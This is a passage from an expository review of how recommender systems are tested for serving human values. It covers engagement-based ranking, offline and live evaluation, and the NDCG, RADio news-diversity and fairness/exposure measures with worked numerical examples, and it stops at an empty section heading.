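# Standard datasets and protocols for testing whether recommender systems serve human values

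## Recommender systems, human values and the call for standard tests

Recommender systems are programs that select and rank items for each user, usually without the user typing a query. They fill social media feeds, order stories in news apps, suggest songs and rank products in online shops. Researchers use the term recommender alignment for the degree to which recommendations serve the values of users, other affected people and society. "Values" has its everyday meaning here. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) use the word for whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as usefulness, well-being, privacy, diversity and safety.

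Showing that one recommender serves a human value better than another requires a way to test it. Most tests in the field measure only how well a system predicts what people will click, rate or watch. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) argued in *What are you optimizing for?* that standard tests aimed at alignment would greatly speed up the field. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of how recommenders choose items and what the usual tests and scores can detect.

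### How a recommender chooses

A large platform may have only a fraction of a second to choose from many millions of items, so it cannot run its best model on all of them and works in stages instead. First, in candidate selection, a fast method picks out some hundreds or thousands of items that might suit the user. A slower and more accurate model then scores each candidate. Finally, a re-ranking step compares the best-scoring items with one another and adjusts their order, for instance so that one author or topic does not fill the screen.

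Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, made one such funnel public in *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The system starts with on the order of 100 million videos. Its first stage passes on 8,000, and later stages cut that to 3,000, then 500, 120 and 10. The system finally outputs six videos, and the user may leave before watching them all.

The score in the middle of the process usually rests on predicted engagement, meaning behaviour in normal use that platforms take as a sign of value. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version builds the main feed. It gathers about 1,700 posts. For each one a model predicts 15 probabilities, among them the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it or repost it. The base score is a weighted sum:

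score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X (2026) gives the same formula for a later release, from May 2026. In that release, predicted blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, and a further step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. The pattern also appears outside social media. *DRanker* (2026) reports that the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage predicts engagement with each film or series and how long that engagement will last.

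The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. With equal weights of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, A scores 0.37 and B scores 1.39, so B ranks first. Bekavac and Mayer recount that one analyst reported this ratio from X's 2023 documentation. The order changes because someone decided that replies matter more, while the predictions about the user stay the same. Outsiders cannot check that decision for the 2025 system, because all 30 ranking weights in the published code default to zero and X sets the real values elsewhere.

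### Why a click can mislead

A reader who clicks on a headline that promises an astonishing fact but withholds it may find two thin paragraphs and leave annoyed. The log records the same click as it would for an article the reader was glad to have found. A system trained to predict clicks will therefore promote similar headlines, and a test that counts clicks will score this as a success. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues lists clickbait among the earliest recognised cases of misaligned recommendation. Platforms responded with signals that are harder to game, such as time spent on the page, and most large platforms later trained clickbait classifiers on human-labelled examples.

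Other kinds of engagement have the same weakness. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to posts because they are angry and watch addictive videos because they are tempted. In the example above, Post B may have its high chance of a reply because it is infuriating.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the size of the gap on one platform. Meta asked randomly chosen users a single question, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the answers with the rules it had been using to infer interest. Those rules had a precision of 48.3%, which means that fewer than half of the videos they marked as a match were a match by the viewer's own account. Interest in a video is also far from well-being or being well informed,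 and it would be surprising if engagement tracked those more closely.

Survey answers like these are one alternative to behaviour. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues names three sources of data about value on a platform:

- Behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, shares and watch time. It is more plentiful than the other two by orders of magnitude, but it reflects the circumstances of use as well as preference. If older people read more slowly, for example, a measure based on reading time will overstate their satisfaction.
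- Surveys, which can put a direct question. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time. Only a small share of users ever see such a question, and both its wording and the wish to give a respectable answer affect the results.
- Human annotation, usually by paid raters. It can also come from users who report a post, or from professionals: editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate stories for importance and public service value. Annotation is costly, and raters often disagree about contested categories.

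Companies often combine the first two by training a model to predict users' survey answers from their behaviour. The model can then make predictions for all users, the great majority of whom were never surveyed. These predictions are still a proxy, a substitute for something not directly observed, and according to the synthesis, operators must keep checking them against real answers.

### Three ways to test

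An offline evaluation uses only stored data, so no users see the recommendations. The researcher hides part of a log, such as the last few items each person clicked, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items near the top. The method is inexpensive, and other researchers can repeat it exactly if they have the same data. But it measures only agreement with recorded reactions, and people could react only to what an earlier system had shown them. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, note that even complete and unbiased data might miss the effects of the interface, long-term satisfaction, and the feedback loop in which recommendations shape the behaviour that later recommendations learn from.

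In a user study, people try the system under controlled conditions, often with a set task. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026), a review of tools that suggest code to programmers, gives the example of asking participants to find and fix a defect. Researchers can watch participants, question them and test what they learned, which they cannot do with logs. However, user studies have few participants, the participants know they are being studied, and a short laboratory session may not resemble months of ordinary use.

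A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns real users to different versions of the recommender and compares the results. Users do not know which version they have. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the subject, compares this to a drug trial, in which patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the change in the system. Live tests require access to a running platform and put its customers at some risk, which limits how many a company can run at once. They also measure only what the company chose to record, so a test that records only clicks gives a good estimate of the effect on clicks but does not measure other effects.

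In its survey project, Meta first trained a model on survey answers and checked it offline against collected responses, where precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. It then ran live tests on more than 10 million users, in which high survey ratings went up by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Only the live tests could establish that people answered differently after receiving the changed feed, because the offline check measured how well the model predicted answers people had already given. Meta was reporting on its own product, and the outcomes were survey ratings and engagement, so the results don't establish whether anyone was better off a year later.

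Companies commonly use offline evaluation to decide which ideas deserve a live test. Academics seldom have a platform to experiment on, so they tend to stop at the offline stage. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count showing that more than 70% of published studies rely on offline evaluation. The share can be higher in work that looks beyond accuracy. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching recommendations to the mix of a user's interests, found that 88% of studies were offline, 8% involved user studies and only one paper (2%) ran a live experiment. Rampisela (2026) observes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that research on fairness also relies mostly on offline experiments. This reliance matters because offline and live results sometimes disagree.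 One reason, according to *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on their Algorithms* (2022), is that an offline evaluation assesses an algorithm, while a live test assesses everything the user encounters, including the screen layout.

### Scoring a list and comparing two rankings

Offline studies often score ranked lists with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top, where people are more likely to look. In its simplest form, an item is either relevant or not, and a relevant item at rank r receives a credit of 1 / log₂(r + 1), which is 1 at the first rank, about 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third.

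If two items are relevant to a user and the recommender places them at ranks 1 and 3, the list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put them at ranks 1 and 2 and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. NDCG is the first score divided by the second, 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. If the same items were at ranks 9 and 10, NDCG would be about 0.36. Researchers average NDCG over many users.

The NDCG formula does not define "relevant". Parajuli and colleagues count a short video as relevant if the user watched for at least 85% of its length or, in a stricter version, at least twice its length. For films, they use people's stated interest in watching. One could also label an item relevant because a reader said it helped them understand an election. The calculation would be the same, but the score would mean something different, so a high NDCG is evidence about a value only to the extent that the labels are evidence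 about that value.

A second useful number, Kendall's tau, measures how far two tests agree when they rank the same recommenders. It compares the systems in pairs. Suppose an offline test ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E from best to worst and a live test ranks them B, C, A, E, D. Of the 10 possible pairs, the tests disagree about three (A and B, A and C, D and E) and agree about seven. With no ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Although tau is well above zero here, a company that trusted the offline test would have launched A, which came third with real users.

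### Whether a measure captures the value

NDCG and tau cannot show whether a test measures what its designers care about. To determine that, researchers borrow from the social sciences, which have long had to measure constructs, or things that cannot be observed directly, such as quality of life and political ideology. Milli and colleagues propose treating the value of a recommendation as a construct.

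Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The term comes from 1955 work by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, according to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023). Suppose a news app measures "informedness" by counting the political articles a person opens. The count would be repeatable and precise but have poor construct validity, because someone could get an excellent score by opening 40 articles that repeat one false story.

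No one can directly observe how informed a person really is, so the evidence has to be indirect. One kind is convergent validity, meaning that two measures meant to capture the same thing agree. The news app could give readers a quiz on current events, rank its candidate recommenders once by quiz results and once by articles opened, and compute Kendall's tau between the rankings. Parajuli and colleagues apply the same idea to offline evaluation by comparing rankings of recommenders from ordinary, patchy logs with rankings from smaller datasets in which users reacted to far more of the items.

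Agreement of this kind can make a measure look better than it is. Two scores that both depend on clicks, for example, may agree closely because clickbait inflates both. It therefore also helps to check discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not simply track something unrelated. If the informedness score ranked recommenders exactly as a count of celebrity stories did, it would be hard to argue that it measured informedness. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) applies both checks to evaluation methods, along with a more basic check of whether the method is consistent in theory with the value its designer holds. For example, a platform that wants to serve all its users should not average satisfaction over subscribers alone.

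### The claim of 2021

The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues started from cases in which companies had changed their recommenders to serve a particular value. Facebook acted against clickbait, Spotify gave lesser-known artists exposure, and Twitter tried to define healthy conversation. The companies tended to name a problem, find a way to measure it, usually with a model trained on labelled examples, and then adjust the ranking. Stray and colleagues thought this approach was too slow and reactive because it dealt with one problem at a time, often after the problem had spread. A fix could also do damage elsewhere. For instance, moving from clicks to time spent in the app might reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

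They proposed better measures as part of the remedy. Many measures for recommenders already existed, they wrote, but it remained an open question which were most useful for value alignment in each domain. They predicted that standard datasets or protocols for a particular domain "will greatly accelerate progress on recommender alignment", but gave no example of a domain where this had happened. Agreed datasets of this kind are still scarce.

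The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the forecast. It argues that recommenders should learn values through continuing interaction with users, and reports a general sentiment that offline benchmarks are becoming less meaningful, which it takes as a further sign that "static values training data sets are inadequate". That conclusion is about data for training a system, while the forecast is about data for testing one, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. But offline benchmarks are tests, so doubts about them also bear on the forecast.

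The call for standard "data sets or protocols" raises two questions. If everyone working on, say, news recommendation used the same data and the same written procedure, would they find out sooner which systems serve readers' values, and would the findings hold once those systems reached real readers? Can a dataset fixed on a certain date represent values at all, when values vary with context and people may discover what they want only by using the system? A protocol is the full written procedure of a test and can call for fresh surveys or a live experiment, so an objection to static data might rule out a shared dataset but not a shared protocol.

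## Turning a value into an offline measure: diversity in news

Before researchers can share a test of whether recommenders serve a value, someone has to turn the value into something a computer can calculate from stored data. The work takes five steps:

1. Name the value, and say whose value it is.
2. Choose one interpretation of it.
3. Say what would be visible in the recommendations if they served the value in that sense.
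4. Write that observation as a formula.
5. Apply the formula to a few made-up lists for which the right answer is obvious, and see whether it gives that answer.

News diversity is a useful example of all five steps because researchers have published theory, formulas and code for measuring it, as well as a fair number of doubts.

People favour diverse news for different reasons. Ten stories about one football match may bore a reader. A publisher may hope that variety will keep subscribers. A small political party wants its positions to reach voters, and a society has an interest in citizens hearing about the same important events. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues lists users, content producers, platforms and people who never use the system among those with a stake in a recommender. Anyone who defines a measure of diversity should therefore state whose interest it is meant to serve.

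*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) starts from the interest of society. It follows the Council of Europe in treating diversity as a means of supporting democratic values, not as a goal in itself. That settles the first step but leaves the second open, because people disagree about what democracy requires of its citizens.

### Four ideas of democracy

In 2019, the information law scholar Natali Helberger described what four models of democracy would imply for a news recommender. The 2020 paper turns each model into requirements for a list of articles.

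In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, so the recommender should follow each reader's tastes in subject and style. Cat videos and celebrity news are acceptable as long as the reader chose them freely. In the participatory model, citizens have an active role in public life. Readers should get the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles, at a level of difficulty that suits them and with political views in proportion to their weight in society. The deliberative model puts public reasoning first, so the recommender should give equal space to rival views, presented in a calm tone. The critical model focuses on inequality, so its recommender favours marginalised voices. It also leaves room for emotional and provocative writing, on the grounds that a demand for civility can shut people out.

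These differences affect how much coverage each party gets. Suppose one party has 60% support and three others share the rest equally. A participatory recommender would give the large party about 60% of the political coverage, and a deliberative one would give it 25%. A critical one might give it 7%, if it weighted parties by the inverse of their support. Vrijenhoek and colleagues regard none of the models as inherently better and leave the choice to each news organisation.

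*Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners at three Dutch public service organisations: a broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. Even in this narrower field, each practitioner considered different aspects when putting together a diverse list, although the researchers had expected a fairly settled idea of diversity.

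### Five measures

The third step is to say what one would observe. The 2020 paper proposes five things to look for:

- Calibration is how closely the list matches what the reader has read before, in topic or in difficulty.
- Fragmentation is how far different readers receive different news events. It requires software that groups articles about the same event.
- Activation is how emotional the articles are, compared with the articles that were available.
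- Representation is how the list divides its attention among political viewpoints. In practice, researchers count mentions of parties and politicians.
- Alternative voices concerns who is speaking: the share of people from minority or marginalised groups among those the articles mention.

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) summarises the score each model of democracy would favour. A low score means the list is close to its point of comparison, and a dash means the model sets no target.

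| Model | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (difficulty) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | low | low | high | – | – | – |
| Participatory | high | low | low | medium | proportional | medium |
| Deliberative | – | – | low | low | equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | high | inverse | high |

The same fragmentation score can therefore count as a success for a liberal newsroom and a failure for a participatory one.

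### One formula for all five

The original formulas were hard to compare because calibration ran from 0 upwards without limit, activation ran from −1 to 1, and only fragmentation took the order of the articles into account. The RADio framework, first published in 2022 and extended in the 2024 paper, puts all five measures into one form. Each compares the distribution of categories in the recommended list with the distribution in a reference, which may be the reader's history, the pool of available articles or another reader's list. Vrijenhoek reduces the design of such a measure to four decisions: what to count, what to compare it with, whether the difference should be large or small, and whether position in the list matters.

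RADio's preferred way of comparing the distributions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of a category in the reference, Q its share in the list, and M the average of P and Q. Then

divergence = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q / M)

with both sums running over all the categories. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

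For example, a reader's history might be 80% politics and 20% sport, with the same split in the recommended list, while the article pool is half politics and half sport. When the list is compared with the history, P, Q and M are equal in each category, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. When the list is compared with the pool, M is 65% politics and 35% sport. The sum for the pool is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.35), or about 0.068. The sum for the list is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.35), or about 0.078. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.07.

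The list is perfect if diversity means serving the reader's own interests, but it falls short if diversity means giving each reader a fair sample of what the newsroom published. The results differ because the same formula compares the same list with a different reference in each case.

RADio reports the square root of this number, so 0.07 becomes 0.27. The square root behaves like an ordinary distance, and the made-up examples below use it.

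The example ignores the order of the articles. Readers often stop before the end of a list, so by default RADio gives the article at rank r a weight of 1/r, which falls faster with rank than the weights in NDCG. If five politics articles come first and five sport articles follow, a plain count gives an even split, the same as the pool. With rank weights, politics makes up 78% of the weighted list, and the divergence from the pool rises from 0 to 0.25.

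### What average distance leaves out

The older approach to diversity measures a list of recommendations without comparing it to a reference. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls such general-purpose measures descriptive and contrasts them with normative measures, which researchers tie to democratic aims. The best-known descriptive measure is intra-list distance, the average distance between all pairs of articles in the list, usually based on how different their words are.

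A ten-article version of the example has eight articles on politics and two on sport. The distance between two articles is 1 if their topics differ and 0 if they match. Of the 45 pairs, 16 mix topics, so the score is 0.36. A list with two politics articles and eight on sport also scores 0.36, although this reader would find it a very different feed. An even split always scores highest, at 0.56, regardless of what the reader wanted or what happened that day.

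The result also depends on which differences count. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Reiter-Haas and Lex, 2025) gives an example with two topics (climate and immigration) and four frames, or angles on a topic (health, culture, security and economy). With topic and frame weighted equally, four articles score 0.33 if they vary only in topic, 0.42 if they vary only in frame, and 0.75 if they vary in both. Reiter-Haas and Lex warn that the most diverse list is seldom the best, since a list must also be relevant to the reader and not spread misinformation.

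Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 on a public log of reading on Microsoft's news site. They tested four trained neural recommenders, plus one that picked the most popular articles and one that picked at random. Intra-list distance hardly separated the four trained systems, which all scored between 0.98 and 0.99. On topic calibration they scored between 0.57 and 0.58, against 0.66 for random lists, which confirms that the trained systems follow readers' habits more closely. The normative measures did not separate the trained systems very well either; representation scores, for instance, ranged only from 0.12 to 0.14.

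### Checking cases with a known answer

RADio passes the easiest checks by construction, because identical distributions score 0 and distributions with nothing in common score 1. Slightly harder cases are a problem because the divergence doesn't show in which direction the distributions differ.

The 2020 version of Alternative voices was a ratio that rose above 1 when a list mentioned proportionally more minority people than the pool did (one sentence in the paper states this backwards). The RADio version records only the size of the difference, not its direction. If 20% of the people mentioned in the pool belong to a minority, a list that mentions none of them scores 0.33, and so does a list in which they make up 57%. The critical model's target is a high score, so a recommender could move towards it by dropping minorities altogether. Activation has the same weakness, because a list can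 diverge from the pool by being either angrier or calmer. Reporting the share of minority mentions, or the average strength of emotion, alongside the divergence would show which way the list differs.

A random selection is another check, because on average it should mirror the pool. Yet in the 2024 experiment the random recommender had the highest divergence on every measure, including 0.26 on representation. Short lists explain some of this. If the pool is evenly split, about a third of random ten-article lists will divide 7–3 or more unevenly, which scores at least 0.17. Divergence is never negative, so these chance imbalances do not cancel out. But the researchers scored the trained systems on ten-article lists too, so list length alone cannot explain why random lists diverged about twice as far from the pool as the trained systems' lists did.

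### What the toolkits compute

Researchers can now run these measures without writing the formulas themselves, using the open-source toolkit presented in *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025). The toolkit covers the whole process from labelling articles to scoring lists. It computes the five RADio measures and five generic ones, including intra-list distance and the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality). The paper compares it with 11 other toolkits. Six of them measure more than accuracy, but none includes recommenders designed around a social norm.

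The researchers tested the toolkit on Danish, English and German news datasets, without rank weights. They included their own recommender, D-RDW, which is designed to recommend articles with a set mix of political parties and emotional tones. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a system scores an article the user clicked above one the user did not click. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the Danish data, D-RDW scored 0.55, about the same as the neural systems, but on the English data it scored 0.51, while the neural systems scored between 0.59 and 0.63.

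The toolkit's results also show how easily the target can be set wrongly. Its table of best achievable scores lists 1.0, the maximum divergence from the pool, for both activation and representation. *D-RDW* (2025), a paper by the same four researchers, explains that the Danish dataset does not divide party mentions or sentiment equally, so the researchers "aim for large divergence values". Moving away from an unbalanced pool is sensible up to a point. If the pool gives one party 80% of mentions and another 20%, a list that mentions both equally scores 0.27. A list that mentions only the smaller party scores 0.78, so maximising divergence would favour that list over the equal one.

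In the Danish results, a newsroom that wanted equal treatment of parties would choose the wrong system if it went by the representation score. LSTUR, a neural system, scored 0.37 on representation. When the researchers re-ranked its lists in response to a simulated reader with party and tone preferences, the score doubled to 0.74, the highest of any system. But the Gini coefficient for parties, where 0 means perfect equality, fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. D-RDW scored lower on representation, at 0.56, but had a party Gini of 0.25, exactly its target.

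The 2020 paper by Vrijenhoek and colleagues had already warned against simply maximising divergence and proposed a better solution, changing the reference distribution. For equal representation, one compares the list with an equal distribution, and for inverse representation, with the inverse of the pool's distribution. The target divergence is 0 in both cases, so a low score is always good, and readers of the results can see the value judgement in the choice of reference.

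### The labels and the reference

A formula based on party mentions requires counting them in every article, which no newsroom has the staff to do by hand. The toolkits therefore use software to recognise names, link politicians to parties, estimate emotion, assess difficulty and group stories by event. Each program makes mistakes, and some of the labels are poor measures of the concepts they are meant to represent.

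Alternative voices is the clearest case. In the 2024 experiment, the software counted a person as a minority voice if it recognised their name but could not link it to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include an obscure banker but exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that it is "largely oversimplified". Even perfect identification would not be enough because, as the 2020 paper notes, an article may mention minority people only from someone else's perspective or in a negative light.

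Activation is based on the assumption that strongly emotional writing moves people to act, but anger can also make people withdraw. Representation treats all parties as equally different from each other, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

Errors distort the scores most when their rates differ between groups. Suppose a program recognises 90% of mentions of government politicians, who are well known, but only 60% of mentions of the opposition. A list with 40% government and 60% opposition mentions would look equally split, since 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36. RADio had no correct labels for checking its own pipeline, so a team relying on these scores should label a sample of articles by hand and publish the error rates for each group.

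The pool is a convenient reference, but using it hides any bias it contains. If a newspaper hardly covers a party, a recommender that hardly recommends articles about that party will score well. The 2024 paper suggests looking outside the organisation, for instance to the output of competitors or the distribution of parties in government. Each option also requires a judgement. Seats won at the last election, for example, would give no weight to a movement founded since.

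Smaller decisions, such as how finely articles are categorized, also affect the scores. In the 2024 experiment, calibration for the same lists averaged around 0.6 with broad categories such as news and sport, and around 0.8 with subcategories such as American football. Definitions also vary between papers. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses "alternative voices" to mean the diversity of frames relative to the user's history, which has nothing to do with minority groups. Two papers could therefore both use RADio to calculate scores for alternative voices and measure different things.

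### Whether readers notice or benefit

A measure can be calculated correctly and still track something that makes no difference to anyone. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022), users of a custom-built news app found diversified recommendations about as useful as other users found recommendations based on their preferences, which is encouraging for newsrooms that fear losing readers. The diversified feed was also associated with greater tolerance for opposing views. Vrijenhoek cites this study and two others as evidence that readers find it hard to tell diversified recommendations from ordinary ones. The difference in score may be too small for people to notice, or it may concern features they do not think of as diversity.

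Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, tested two of the five measures directly. In an experimental news app, 715 people in the Netherlands read about a proposed transgender law. The articles varied in activating language (two levels) and alternative voices (three levels). The researchers then measured support for the policy, tolerance and willingness to take part in politics, and found very small effects at best. This does not show that the measures are worthless, because one session is only a brief exposure and the researchers found it hard to construct an alternative voice. But nobody can yet infer democratic benefits from a better score on these measures. Effects may also differ between readers. Ludwig, Nikolajevic and colleagues, in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, found that a politically balanced feed in Germany reduced hostility between political camps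 among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views.

### Who chooses the interpretation

If the choice of model and reference decides the score, it matters who makes that choice. Vrijenhoek's thesis describes four workshops in which seven to ten editors, engineers and business staff at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet designed measures for their own recommenders. They wanted each list to reflect the paper's overall mix of topics, and they wanted serious news near the top of the page. One participant said that giving each political party equal time was not the paper's job. Another accepted that the recommendations would be biased, as long as the newsroom chose the direction.

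They had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, such as politics and business. After working through actual numbers, they asked whether weather and crime counted as hard news and concluded that the definition was poor. What is newsworthy also changes quickly. Drones, for example, were a niche subject until Russian drones appeared over Copenhagen. Two earlier efforts to evaluate the same newspaper's recommender had produced quite different measures.

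The workshops included no readers. Vrijenhoek agrees that readers should take part but argues that editors should go first, because editors are trained to balance the news, while readers overestimate how much news they read and seldom use the controls a recommender offers. This is a reasonable argument for having editors draft the measure, but a weaker one for giving them the right to set the target, since readers can have a legitimate view on how much coverage a minority deserves even if they can't detect a shortfall in their own feed. Vrijenhoek also concedes that a recommender can reflect editors' wishes without benefiting society, particularly at a company that depends on advertising.

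A company free to choose its own interpretation of diversity can pick one its existing system already satisfies, publish a good score and change nothing. Vrijenhoek accepts that flexible measures carry this risk, but argues that defining a measure forces an organisation to state what it cares about and how it counts it. Outsiders can then examine that statement even without access to the code.

The reply is persuasive because an organisation that leaves diversity unmeasured is still making the choice. According to the 2024 paper, most current recommenders already fit the liberal model, though nobody intended this, because their developers built them to follow users' preferences. Readers who object to that have little to dispute when the company keeps the relevant numbers private, as X does with its ranking weights. If a newspaper announces a target of equal coverage for all parties, critics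 can dispute the target and recalculate the score with a different reference. This works only if the organisation publishes the reference, the target and the labelling method, preferably before it sees the results.

Vrijenhoek concludes that standardisation is inherently at odds with diversity, because each organisation needs room for its own definition. A shared benchmark therefore cannot produce a single ranking of the most diverse recommenders, but it could still provide common labels, a common formula and a small set of published references, with a separate score for each reference. Liberal and deliberative newsrooms could then reach different decisions from the same results.

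## Offline measures of fairness, satisfaction and safety

Measuring fairness, satisfaction and safety takes the same steps as measuring diversity in news, from naming the value to trying the formula on easy cases, but each presents a different problem. Fairness has dozens of formulas, many of which give conflicting results. Satisfaction has a simple formula but hardly any labels to use with it. Recent safety tests have plenty of labels, but software produced many of them.

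### Fairness to users

A recommender can be unfair to the people who use it or to the people whose work it ranks. On a job site, the same person can be a user when the site suggests vacancies and an item when it ranks applicants for an employer.

Fairness to users usually means that recommendations work about equally well for everyone. Researchers compute an accuracy score, such as NDCG, for each user and measure how much the scores differ between groups or individuals. Comparing groups requires data on characteristics such as gender or age, which researchers often lack for legal and privacy reasons.

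Comparing groups and comparing individuals can give very different results. In Rampisela's example, 912 users are split into two groups with average NDCG of 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini coefficient is only 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across individuals, because some members of each group get good lists and others get poor ones. Rampisela picked these groups by hand, and one has only 11 members. But group scores also tended to hide individual differences in tests of eight recommenders on three datasets, however the researchers grouped the users.

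Some researchers argue that recommendations should be more accurate for paying subscribers than for people who use a service for free. Others start from the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment. Rampisela's thesis measures this by taking the difference in accuracy between each pair of users, weighting it by how similar the users are, and averaging over all pairs. Two users with a similarity of 0.9 and NDCG scores of 0.8 and 0.3 contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a pair with the same gap but a similarity of 0.1 contributes 0.05. A drawback is that a person with unusual tastes hardly affects the score, however bad their recommendations are, because few other users resemble them.

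### Exposure

Musicians, sellers and job applicants depend on exposure, which is how likely people are to see an item given how often and how high the recommender places it. Stored data seldom show what people looked at, so researchers assume that attention falls with rank, often using the NDCG discount, 1 / log₂(r + 1) for rank r.

Suppose a recruitment site ranks two applicants whose relevance to a job is 0.81 and 0.80. The applicant at rank 1 receives an exposure of 1 and the one at rank 2 receives 0.63. The second applicant is about 1% less relevant but receives 37% less exposure. Swapping them would only move the disadvantage to the other person. Exposure can be proportional to relevance only when averaged over many lists. If the first applicant were on top in about 51% of them, the two would average exposures of about 0.82 and 0.81.

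The size of the gap also depends on the assumption about attention. If attention falls as 1/rank, the second applicant receives 0.5. If a reader has an 80% chance of continuing after each item, the second applicant receives 0.8. Published fairness measures use both of these assumptions and others, so two papers can report different exposure for identical lists.

Some measures of exposure ignore relevance. They are easy to compute because they need only the recommended lists and the catalogue, but a film service could improve its score by recommending obscure films to people who will dislike them. A perfect score may also be impossible. If 100 users each see ten items from a catalogue of 2,000, the lists have only 1,000 places, so at least half the items get no exposure and the Gini coefficient cannot fall below 0.5. Rampisela's thesis therefore rescales several measures so that the ends of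 the scale match the fairest and least fair results the data allow.

### Combining fairness with relevance

Other measures try to capture fairness and relevance in a single number. Rampisela's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, includes a comparison of nine of them from *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took four recommenders, each with and without a step that promotes rarely shown items, and tested them on data about music, beauty products, short videos and films. They ranked the eight resulting systems by each measure and computed Kendall's tau between the rankings. The measures formed three clusters:

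- IAA, HD and II-F compare an item's exposure, or the clicks it can expect, with its relevance to each user. They follow accuracy, with a tau of between 0.57 and 1 against NDCG and similar scores.
- MME, AI-F and two versions of IFD compare items with one another or add up exposure across users first. They mostly side with the exposure-only measures and often contradict accuracy, with a tau as low as −1.
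- IBO and IWO give the share of items that do at least 10% better or worse than they would in a random ranking. Their tau against accuracy ran from −0.64 to 0.77, depending on the measure and dataset.

Anyone who reports II-F as evidence of fairness is therefore mostly reporting accuracy a second time. The scores are also hard to interpret. In a simulation with 1,000 users, the researchers began with a system that showed everyone the same ten items, which were relevant to only one user. They then replaced items step by step until every user had ten relevant items of their own. Five of the nine measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015 throughout, on scales where 0 means perfectly fair, so even the initial system scored as almost perfectly fair.

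One version of IFD gives its best score to a system that places every relevant item last. The measure divides each relevant item's exposure by its relevance and penalises differences in this ratio between items. Exposure falls steeply at the top of a ranking and hardly at all near the bottom, so two equally relevant items differ in exposure by 0.37 at ranks 1 and 2, but by only about 0.00001 at ranks 999 and 1,000.

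Rampisela and colleagues advise measuring fairness and relevance separately. They discourage using measures that correlate with accuracy, since most studies already report accuracy. They consider IBO and IWO the most usable of the measures that combine fairness and relevance, but urge caution because results vary so much between datasets.

In these experiments the fairest system was almost never the most accurate, so separate scores do not settle which system to launch. To help developers choose, the thesis uses an algorithm to find the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that the test data allow. The developer picks a target among them by deciding how much each should count, and each system is scored by its distance from that target. This makes the value judgement visible, as a published reference distribution does for news diversity. The best possible accuracy still needs checking,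 because *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) notes that some accuracy scores cannot reach their maximum for every user. For example, a person with three relevant items in the test data can have at most three hits in a list of ten.

Exposure measures suit music services, marketplaces and recruitment, where being seen brings income or a chance of work. They fit news less well, because few people would want a minor story to get as much exposure as an election result.

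### Predicting satisfaction from a few answers

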